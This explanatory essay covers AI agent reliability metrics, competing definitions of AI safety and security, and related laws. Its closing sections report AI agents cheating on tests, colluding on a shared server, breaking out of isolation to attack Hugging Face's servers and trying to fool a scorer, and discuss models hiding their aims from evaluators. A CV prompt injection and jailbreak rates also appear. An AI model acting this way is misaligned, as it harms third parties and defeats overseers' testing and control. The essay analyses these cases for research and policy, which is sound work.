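AI agents are hard to judge by the engineering definition of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this definition requires a clear idea of what counts as failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. An agent that browses the web and uses other people's software has none of these. The team therefore measured four things separately: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability, and safety, which they define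 as limited damage when something goes wrong.

To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers gave an agent each task five times and calculated

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task $t$. An agent that always completes 60 percent of the tasks and never completes the rest scores 1. Another that has a 60 percent chance on every task has the same accuracy, but over many runs it would score only 0.04. A company could keep the consistent agent away from the tasks it cannot do.

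Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. If it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, it is well *calibrated*. It also needs to be more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong, which is called *discrimination*. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to check.

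Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits minor violations in 8 percent of tasks therefore scores $1 - 0.08 \times 0.25 = 0.98$, and so does one that commits severe violations in 2 percent. Most companies would not consider the two agents equally safe if a severe violation meant losing their customers' data. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

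They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with technical faults such as failed connections, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

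In these tests, safety improved more than consistency. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but their consistency hardly changed. Calibration also improved noticeably. An agent can also complete a task unsafely. In one of the team's illustrations, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm follows, but an impostor could have changed the booking the same way.

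The results have limits. The team had only 26 τ-bench tasks left after removing faulty ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals with such scores, which is especially important with so few tasks. Another AI model judged the safety violations, and the tests did not include attacks.

Later evidence on whether more capable models are more reliable is mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, at diagnosing the causes of faults. Given three attempts at each case, Sol solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once than Luna did. But Luna solved 32 to 36 percent of cases on some attempts and not others, compared with 7 or 8 percent for Sol, so most of the gain was in reliability. This suggests that the relationship between capability and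 reliability depends on the task. It does not refute Rabanser and colleagues, who accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent.

In *SWE Atlas* (May 2026), coding agents were still far from consistent. They completed a third to half as many tasks in all three attempts as they completed at least once.

A model can also be consistent by failing every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks in one category on all three attempts. It would score 1 for consistency of outcome on those tasks, but it is not reliable at them.

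### Failures that are only reliability problems

If AI safety means preventing failures from corrupted data, poor design and hacking, then every such failure is a safety problem, including those that could hurt nobody. A mislabelled photograph may lead a photo album to file a cat under "dogs". An overcautious shuttle may stop at a kerb where passengers can get off and walk. An agent may produce a report in the wrong format, which its user notices and corrects. These are only reliability problems, unless someone depends on the correct result for protection.

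It is better to classify a fault by the harm it could cause than by the result of a single event. A car that misreads a stop sign on an empty road harms nobody, but the same fault could kill someone at a busy junction. Calling it a safety problem gives developers a reason to investigate before anyone gets hurt. The skipped identity check should be classified as a safety problem for the same reason.

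Calling a fault a safety problem when it has no plausible route to harm mostly blurs the subject. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, complains that people mistake the reliability of models for AI safety. The textbook chapter *Safety* reports great interest in making models robust, often with no attention to what happens when they still make mistakes. It suggests feeding wrong predictions into a finished product so that its builders have to make it safe despite them.

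Confusing safety with reliability can lead to bad decisions. If the town counted every failure as a safety failure, it would record 10,000 for the cautious shuttle and 100 for the bold one, and buy the bold one even though it causes 25 times as much harm. The cautious shuttle's makers could also improve their record by making it stop less often when it is unsure, which would probably injure more people.

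## How safety differs from security

Under the three-source definition, hacking is a cause of failure, so defence against attackers is part of AI safety. Many engineers would call that work security and give it to a different team. The several proposals for separating safety from security don't all draw the line in the same place.

### Dividing by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University distinguish safety from security by whether harm is intended. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. Security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore involves something of value, an adversary, and a weakness that the adversary can exploit, while a safety problem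 can arise without an adversary. For example, if a medical system misreads an X-ray, that is a safety problem if the cause is a flaw in the image, but a security problem if the cause is that someone poisoned the system's training data.

In the main example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch garbled messages, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob recalculates it from what he receives. Suppose the checksum is the last digit of the sum of the message's digits. For a payment of 250, the checksum is 7. If noise turns 250 into 270, Bob gets 9 and knows that something went wrong. But a forger, Eve, can change 250 to 950 and send the matching checksum, 4, so Bob won't notice the change.

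To stop Eve, Alice can use a message authentication code, $\mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which also depends on a secret key, $k$, that only she and Bob have. Eve cannot calculate the code for her altered message, so she has to guess it. The table shows the chance that Bob accepts an altered message for checksums and codes of realistic length.

| Protection | Heavy random noise | A forger without the key | Someone with the key |
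|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit checksum | 1 in 4.3 billion | Certain | Certain |
| 128-bit authentication code | 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ per guess | Certain |

The checksum is excellent at detecting accidental errors but doesn't protect against Eve, and no amount of testing with random noise would reveal this weakness. The authentication code works against both, which is consistent with Goodfellow's argument about attackers and accidents. But it only lets Bob reject a damaged message, while an error-correcting code, a tool against accidents, lets him repair it. If noise garbles one message in 20, Alice needs both kinds of code to avoid resending 5 percent of her messages.

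The intent test is difficult to apply because investigators often don't know the motive. If all the wrong labels in a dataset are on half-hidden stop signs, random slips are unlikely to be the cause, but an annotator who misunderstood the instructions would leave the same pattern as a saboteur. The developer has to correct the labels whether or not the errors were deliberate.

It can also be unclear whose intent matters. Lin and colleagues describe the crash of a hijacked car as a safety failure that follows from a security breach. The hijacker may well have intended the crash, so it counts as "unintended harm" only from the point of view of the car's makers and passengers.

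Rescorla uses a similar test, whether anyone involved is malicious, and calls it conventional but not universal. The malicious party can be the company that provides the model, since it could steal users' data or design the model to give false answers. Motives can be mixed here too. A company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking may not want to hurt them, but may choose to ignore evidence that the chatbot does.

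### Dividing by what needs protection

Qi and colleagues first distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby with a short version, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm its environment does to the system.

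This test can classify some cases that the three-source definition handles poorly, even when nobody's motive is known. If a thief copies a model, that is a security problem but not a safety problem, because the model still works as before and only its owner has been harmed so far. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants is only a safety problem, because it harms people outside the system and nobody has interfered with it.

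Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, concludes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that threat models are a poor tool for finding the harm a system itself could do, because they deal only with attackers. The hiring program's developers could write an excellent threat model and block every attack in it, and the program could still reject the same applicants.

Qi and colleagues also note that security researchers usually assume an adversary and plan for the worst case, while safety researchers have mostly studied accidents and can often rely on averages. They add that governments and companies often manage safety and security separately. In aviation, safety work includes maintenance standards and flight procedures, while security work includes screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors, and the two need different experts. These differences are historical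 tendencies, and Qi and colleagues note that safety researchers now pay more attention to adversaries than they used to.

Safety and security problems can also cause each other. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose makers have shown that it has a protection against every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets around the check on software updates and installs one that changes how readily the car recognises objects. Even if the makers' hazard analysis was thorough, their conclusion that the car is safe no longer holds. A safety feature, such as an emergency maintenance password, can also give attackers a way in. Zhao therefore wants engineers to study safety and security together but keep separate words for them, so that a reviewer reading a safety claim knows to ask for evidence about attacks as well.

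### Putting one inside the other

Other writers treat many security problems as part of safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) defines machine-learning safety as research that aims to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. This definition is broad enough to include attacks, and Qi and colleagues cite the paper as an example of this approach.

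The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines security more narrowly than safety. A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Security is resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

Some security specialists treat safety as a part of security, rather than the reverse. Qi and colleagues cite Thacker's *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023) as an example. This view makes some sense, because an attacker can exploit almost any design flaw. Thacker's own complaint is that "AI safety" and "AI security" mean different things to different people, which makes it harder to find research on either or to know what a job involves.

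Either meaning of "AI safety" can work if everyone uses the same one. If they don't, Qi and colleagues write, academics might call for "AI safety" rules expecting them to cover attacks, while the officials who write the rules use the narrower meaning. The rules would then leave out attacks without anyone having decided that they should.

### Security without an attacker

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, defines security in a way that does not require an attacker. A system's owner writes a policy that sorts its possible states into authorised and unauthorised, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. For safety, Singhal uses the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What is tolerable depends on society's values, and designers have to allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee.

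Singhal illustrates the difference with a gun. A gun is secure if it is locked in a safe that only its owner can open. A society is safe from guns if people don't get shot, which depends on laws, training and social norms as well as locks.

By these definitions, Singhal argues, the "safety frameworks" that AI companies publish are mostly about security. Each company decides which model capabilities would be dangerous, sets its own thresholds, and judges its safeguards by its own standards. Singhal is right that passing such a check does not show that the public would accept the remaining risk. But the definition of security is very wide. A speed limiter on a driverless shuttle would count as a security device because it enforces a boundary that its maker chose, even though its purpose is to prevent accidents. Singhal accepts that such devices can make people safer, and objects only to treating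 them as proof of safety.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each test to four cases. In the first, a bored user talks a shop's chatbot into insulting people. In the second, someone hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes. In the third, a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards and asks how to build a bomb, but the instructions it gives are useless. In the fourth, an employee tidying a dataset accidentally relabels thousands of images of stop signs, and the model trained on it misreads the signs.

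| Case | Intent | What needs protection | *International AI Safety Report* glossary | Breach of the owner's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Unclear | Security for the safeguard, safety for anyone hurt | Safety, if anyone is hurt | Security |
| Hijacked car | Security, leading to a safety failure | Security, leading to a safety failure | Both | Security |
| Useless bomb advice | Security | Security | Probably neither | Security |
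| Careless edit | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security, if the policy forbade the edit |

The intent test is hard to apply to a curious user who deliberately gets around a chatbot's limits without meaning to cause harm. Qi and colleagues call such users a grey area and give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Guide 51 gives a clearer answer. People will predictably play with a chatbot, so its designers should expect it.

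The choice affects who has to act. If the insults are a safety problem, the shop and the model's developer have to prevent them. If they are a security problem, the shop may treat the user as an attacker and close the account, which could easily punish the wrong person. Rescorla points out that chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, which encourages honest users to try again with more pressure, for example by claiming that they will lose their jobs. Some users also don't know what limits the designers intended. An honest user and an attacker may type the same words, so the developer needs a remedy that doesn't depend on telling them apart.

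By most of the tests, the car hijacking was a security failure that then led to injuries. The carmaker's security engineers should find out how the hijacker got in, but its safety engineers also have work to do. Khlaaf gives the example of a safety requirement that a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users travelling at legal speeds to brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 metres per second squared. A separate controller that enforces this limit can restrain a hijacker as well as a faulty planning program, unless the hijacker has taken over the controller too.

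If a regulator records only the first cause of the crash, the crash will be missing from its safety statistics, and the car will look safer than it is. If the regulator records it under both safety and security, it must count the crash only once in the total.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues described a debate about jailbreaks that produce useless bomb advice. Critics argued that such jailbreaks were not a practical danger because the answers were naive. Qi and colleagues replied that the safeguard is a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure regardless of how useful the answer is. Studying the safeguard separately also prepares developers for more capable models.

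Suppose people make a million attempts a year to get dangerous instructions from a model, and 5 percent get past its safeguard. If one in 50,000 of the resulting answers would really help a criminal, the model gives one such answer a year. If a better model raises that share to one in 500, there are 100 a year, even though the safeguard is as strong as before. To get back to one a year, the developer would have to cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 5 percent to 0.05 percent.

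Someone who looks only at harm would be right to give the first model's safeguard a low priority that year, but the developer would then have to make it 100 times as effective after the better model arrived. The critics' assumption has also become less plausible. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that existing models can already help attackers, for instance with sophisticated cyberattacks. The consequences of a jailbreak also depend on what the model can do besides produce text. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an injected instruction that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run unauthorised code.

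The careless edit is a safety problem by most of the tests, since the employee meant no harm. Yet testing the finished model, as safety work usually does, might catch the edit only after an expensive training run. Alice's authentication code would not catch it at all, because the employee is allowed to change the dataset and the company's software would produce a valid code for the damaged version. The earlier table covers this case in its "someone with the key" column.

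A better protection is to have a second person approve large changes to the data and to keep an earlier copy. This also makes sabotage by an insider harder, so the company can choose it without knowing the employee's motive. But the company has to give someone the job, because a security team that looks only for intruders and a safety team that looks only at the model may both miss what employees do to the data.

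### Grants, medical devices and liability

The distinction between safety and security can affect which research gets funded. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, invited proposals on robustness, rare events and human error for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. According to Qi and colleagues, it explicitly excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was already funding defences against such attacks in a separate programme.

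Defensive research could therefore still find a sponsor, but the split was more awkward for projects that concern both safety and security. For example, training several models on separate data and combining their predictions by vote limits the damage from a few bad records, whether somebody planted them or mislabelled them by mistake. An applicant to the safety programme would have had to justify this method only by its protection against mistakes.

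Medical device regulation shows what can happen when people assume safety rules already cover security. The US Food and Drug Administration required manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that a general duty to manage risk isn't enough, and that the rules have to mention attacks.

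They see a similar gap in AI companies' reports. In Meta's technical report on Llama 2, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. A word count is weak evidence, because authors who use "safety" in the wide sense can discuss attacks under that name. The more serious complaint is that such reports seldom examine their models' vulnerability to attack systematically.

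The distinction may also affect who is liable for harm. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under US law. The first releases a model with no safeguards and could be liable if the model hurts someone. The second follows the best practice available, but a user gets past its safeguards and uses the model to cause harm. A court might decide that the user's action breaks the causal link between the company and the harm. The law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed best practice for stopping such attacks. Even so, a company would have an incentive to describe a failure as an attack, which is another reason for investigators not to rely on the company's label.

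Translation complicates the distinction in international talks. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian has *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues warn that the United States might propose an "AI safety" agreement that includes security, which would surprise countries that have kept the two apart in other negotiations, such as those on nuclear weapons. Zhao suggests that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, which implies guarding and protection, for security. Laws and standards would keep their existing names, since many already use *anquan* for cybersecurity.

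### The renamed institutes

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Zhao says the institute now emphasises national security and criminal misuse. When announcing the change, the government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

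In June 2025 the Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department kept it within NIST and instructed it to arrange voluntary tests with developers and concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

"Security" here differs from what most engineers mean by the word. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the effects of advanced AI on national security. When the British institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is mainly protecting the public from what the model can do, which is safety work if the test is what needs protection. The institute's new name therefore describes whose interests are at stake better than the kind of work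 it does.

Critics feared that the change would narrow the institute's focus, which the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called potentially dangerous. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported the worry that a narrow approach might leave out ethical problems such as biased decisions. A hiring program, for example, can discriminate without any attacker or threat to national security.

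Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that bias and harmful content can't be neatly separated from the rest of the subject. He also said that a new name might change little because earlier policy had been largely ineffective. Dane Sherrets, of the security company HackerOne, told Axios that some of the British institute's safety work seemed to be continuing, such as preventing AI from generating images of child abuse. Researchers and ethical hackers had also been including safety problems in their security tests, and Axios expected them to continue.

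The later record supports these replies on accidents but not on bias. The British institute has continued to study how often models cheat on tests, which involves no attacker. It also still houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But the government had said that the institute would not focus on bias, so critics did not have to infer this from its name. Other regulators may deal with discrimination, but they may not be able to test the most advanced models before release.

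### Three legal definitions

Laws and official codes do not follow any one of these tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack. The part on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backups as one possible remedy. It also covers systems that keep learning after release and might be trained on their own biased output. The part on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how a system behaves, including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

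*For Policy's Sake*, a 2025 post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, describes Article 15 as the core of the Act's AI security obligations. That description fits only part of the article, because its accuracy and robustness requirements apply even when there is no attacker. The author's broader concern, that regulators often treat safety and security as one subject, is more persuasive. Many of the policymakers the author had met thought of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as a kind of security. An official who believes that might think a well-defended system needs no further checks on how it behaves.

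Article 15 comes close to the intent test because it separates faults from attacks. A job applicant who hides an instruction to "rank this candidate first" in a CV is clearly an attacker. The curious user is harder to classify, because a customer with a valid account may not count as an unauthorised third party.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, divides the subject differently. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. The safety commitment covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and making these measures strong enough to withstand jailbreaks. The security commitment is mainly about preventing theft of the model and unauthorised access to it.

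The code therefore puts jailbreaks under safety, whereas Lin and colleagues put them under security. Its division resembles the one in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also helps staff see which commitment is theirs, because the people who train a model have to make it refuse dangerous requests, while the people who run the company's computers have to stop thieves from copying the model.

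California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, puts attacks and accidents under one name. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's internal settings, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, results in harm;
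- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The theft is a security incident under the intent test, while the loss of control will usually be a safety incident. The law treats both as safety incidents because it classifies incidents by the harm they cause. The exception is deception, which counts even if nobody has been hurt, unless it occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

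Singhal objects that this last part leaves out the people who prompted, configured or deployed the model, which makes a failure look like the model's own act. The omission could mislead someone who uses the reports to assign blame. But the developer has the duty to report, so the company cannot avoid accountability under the law by pointing to its model. An early warning would also be less useful if the developer had to work out everyone's share of responsibility before sending it. The state could ask for those details later.

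| Event | Article 15 of the AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental fault | Robustness | Safety | Safety incident if it falls under one of the four kinds |
| Jailbreak | Cybersecurity, if the user is an unauthorised third party | Safety | Safety incident only if it leads to one of the four kinds |
| Theft of a model | Cybersecurity | Security | Safety incident if it leads to death or injury |

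These differences can change what a company has to do. Suppose thieves have copied an advanced model's internal settings, but nobody has been hurt. A developer that has signed the EU code would have to report such a serious breach to the European authorities. In California, the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident, and might become one only after someone used the stolen model to injure people.

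## Harms that fit the definition badly or not at all

The curious user and the car hijacker both made a system do something its makers had tried to prevent. Much of the harm people do with AI does not require such interference. Hoffmann sorts reported harms into six mechanisms. Attacks on AI systems, errors by AI systems and failures of human oversight all fit the three-source definition. Misuse, harm by design and what Hoffmann calls integration harm do not, because they can occur when the program works exactly as its makers intended.

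### Misuse

Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a system that is working as built to do harm, against the developer's wishes. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice generator to make hateful and violent audio in celebrities' voices. Microsoft and OpenAI have reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money.

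People can misuse single-purpose programs too. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so Google's image search had no other pictures to match the phrase and put the ovens at the top of its results. This case is close to corrupted data because the labels were false, but the voice generator had no comparable fault.

The best reason to count misuse as a safety problem is that the developer can often act before anyone gets hurt. The police can look for a fraudster after the fraud, but the developer can refuse the fraudster's request beforehand or limit who may use the most capable models. Under the international standard that Singhal cites, designers are already expected to account for misuse they could reasonably foresee.

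The main objection is that a model usually cannot tell what a user intends. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive business email comes from a fraudster, and a filter refuses 90 percent of fraudulent requests and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 900 fraudulent ones and 49,950 honest ones, or about 55 honest requests for each fraudulent one. Hoffmann concludes that a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. Supporters of a narrower field can add that fraud already has its own laws and investigators, and that engineers skilled at finding mislabelled photographs are not trained to catch criminals.

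This objection is convincing for business emails but much weaker for help with a biological weapon. Few honest users need such help, so refusing it does little harm, and a single success could kill many people.

### Systems built to harm

Some developers want the harm as much as their users do. "Nudify" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, overwhelmingly of women and girls. These apps do more harm the better they work, so preventing their failures would make things worse. Hoffmann also classes some military targeting systems as harm by design and, as a subtler case, the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, which were accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products.

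When a system is designed to cause harm, the remedy depends on whether society accepts that harm. Governments can ban nudify apps, which create fake nude images of real people. Armies may lawfully use weapons against enemy soldiers, so the aim is to prevent excessive harm. A targeting system that mistakes a civilian for a soldier has malfunctioned, and its developers should look for bad data, poor design and tampering, as they would with a car.

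Yampolskiy ranked deliberately harmful AI above every other danger for two reasons. A malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault on purpose, and sceptics who say that dangerous side effects may never appear cannot make that argument about a system built to be dangerous.

But it is unclear what safety researchers could do about deliberately harmful AI, since a malicious designer will not run their tests or install their safeguards. Yampolskiy thought that very little could be done until creating such systems was a crime. People also disagree about which systems are harmful. In his example, an AI that faithfully enforced liberal democracy might look malevolent to the Islamic State, and one that enforced the Islamic State's version of religious law would look malevolent in the West.

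All this suggests leaving harm by design mainly to lawmakers, except when a harmful app might contain a general model that somebody has misused. Outsiders often can't tell whether an app contains such a model or one built for the purpose, but it is worth finding out because a general model's developer may be able to block that use.

### A working system in the wrong place

Integration harm happens when a system does its job and nobody misuses or attacks it, but it still harms the place where it is installed. Starbucks used a program that predicted how busy each shop would be and assigned shifts to match. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Someone paid $15 an hour who worked 32 hours one week and 16 the next would earn $480 and then $240, even if the program had predicted the number of customers perfectly.

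In 2016, Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. An evaluation found that over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who called 911 and were less likely to arrest a suspect. If each dispatch occupied a patrol car for half an hour, 70 of them would use 35 hours of patrol time a day, even if every alert were correct.

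Both cases could count as poor design. Starbucks's program minimised the wrong quantity, because it included the cost of labour but not the value of a predictable income. Avizienis and colleagues might call this a specification fault. But Starbucks apparently got the service it wanted, even though its workers didn't. So whether the program failed depends on whose needs belonged in the specification, which is more a dispute between an employer and its staff than a technical question.

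In Chicago, the detector's design may not have been at fault. The harm came from a decision to send officers to its alerts without enough officers to spare. If "poor design" included that decision, it would also include any purchase that turned out badly, and the term would no longer help anyone find the cause.

Including integration harm in AI safety would make someone responsible for looking for it. Accuracy tests and searches for intruders cannot find it. Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment before a system goes into use, in which the organisation consults the people the system will affect. Starbucks's staff, for example, could have predicted the trouble with their rent without knowing anything about software.

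However, the remedy often has little to do with AI. A law requiring two weeks' notice of shifts would protect workers whether a program or a manager wrote the schedule. It would also apply regardless of the employer's motives, which are hard to establish. Hoffmann assumes that Starbucks did not set out to cause hardship, but admits that recklessness can make integration harm hard to distinguish from harm by design.

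### Harms without an incident

Hoffmann's study leaves out harms that do not happen at a particular time and place, such as the effects of AI's energy consumption, of pupils relying too much on AI, and of artificial companions on people's relationships with each other.

Such harms can be large even if nobody notices them. Suppose a homework assistant causes each of 10 million pupils to lose one day of learning a year. With 200 days in a school year, the total loss is 50,000 school years, but no parent or teacher would notice a pupil falling one day behind. Only comparing large groups of pupils with and without the assistant could reveal the loss.

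The possible losses are large, which is a good reason to include these harms in the definition. Another is that AI companies hold much of the evidence, because they can see how people use their products over months. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering was a small example of the problem, since each flattering reply pleased the user who received it.

A safety team cannot fix problems in society the way it fixes bugs in a program. Pupils, schools and companies may each make reasonable choices that add up to a bad result, and it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of phones or school budgets. Education researchers and energy regulators already study these questions with better tools than safety teams have. It would be sensible to make each developer responsible for measuring its own product's effects on users, and to leave decisions about schools and power stations to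 the people who run them.

### Whether misalignment is only poor design

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is a common example. On one view, misalignment is just poor design. Developers choose the objective, the tasks and the data, so an unwanted aim results from their choices, just as a sign reader's failure in snow results from the choice of photographs. This view helps developers see where to make the repair, and it keeps the responsibility with people.

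The opposing view is that a system that pursues its own aims, and may conceal them, needs a separate category. Yampolskiy's "independently" column is an early form of this view. He described an AI that pretends to be harmless for years and passes every relevant test before it tries to take control, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a "treacherous turn". Yampolskiy also warned that a group of AIs could be dangerous even if each was safe alone.

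The strongest reason for a separate category concerns testing. Let $p$ be the chance that a model misbehaves in a real use, and $r$ the share of tests that it recognises as tests and behaves well in for that reason. The chance that $n$ independent tests find nothing wrong is

$$\big(1 - p(1-r)\big)^n$$

For an ordinary fault, $r$ is zero. If such a fault appears in 1 percent of uses, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is about 1 in 23,000. But if a model recognises 99 percent of tests ($r$ = 0.99), the chance that 1,000 tests find nothing is about 90 percent, although the model still misbehaves in 1 percent of real uses. The developer would need 100 times as many tests to get the same evidence, but would not know this because they don't know $r$.

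A model that hides its aims would also misbehave mostly where checks are weak, whereas a system that reads road signs fails in snow whether or not anyone is watching. The model's average failure rate would therefore be as misleading as that of a system under attack.

People who regard misalignment as poor design can correctly point out that a model's ability to recognise tests also comes from its training. But this doesn't help a developer use the methods that reveal other design faults to detect misalignment.

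Both sides need a way to distinguish misalignment from a simple mistake. METR (2025) suggests one. It attributed the cheating it found in its own tests to misalignment because the models knew that users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. This criterion relies on what a model writes in its reasoning or says when asked, so it would miss a model that hid its knowledge well.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

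In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some were probably impossible, which the test's makers had not intended.

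Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents using the server this way, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

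The attack did nothing for their scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. ("Believed" here, and "knew" below, describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning.)

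Hacking was the source of the failure at Hugging Face, since an intruder exploited weaknesses in its systems. But no outsider had attacked OpenAI's agents, so hacking describes what they did but doesn't explain why. A similar difficulty arises in law. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that the offence requires someone to hack a website knowingly, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

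The evidence for poor design is much stronger. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. It also believes that the agents' habit of contacting each other grew out of training in which they were supposed to cooperate.

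People missed warnings as well. An OpenAI team saw some of the message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents taking the same test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop them. After the attack, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level. This suggests that the agents' original working conditions were a large part of the cause.

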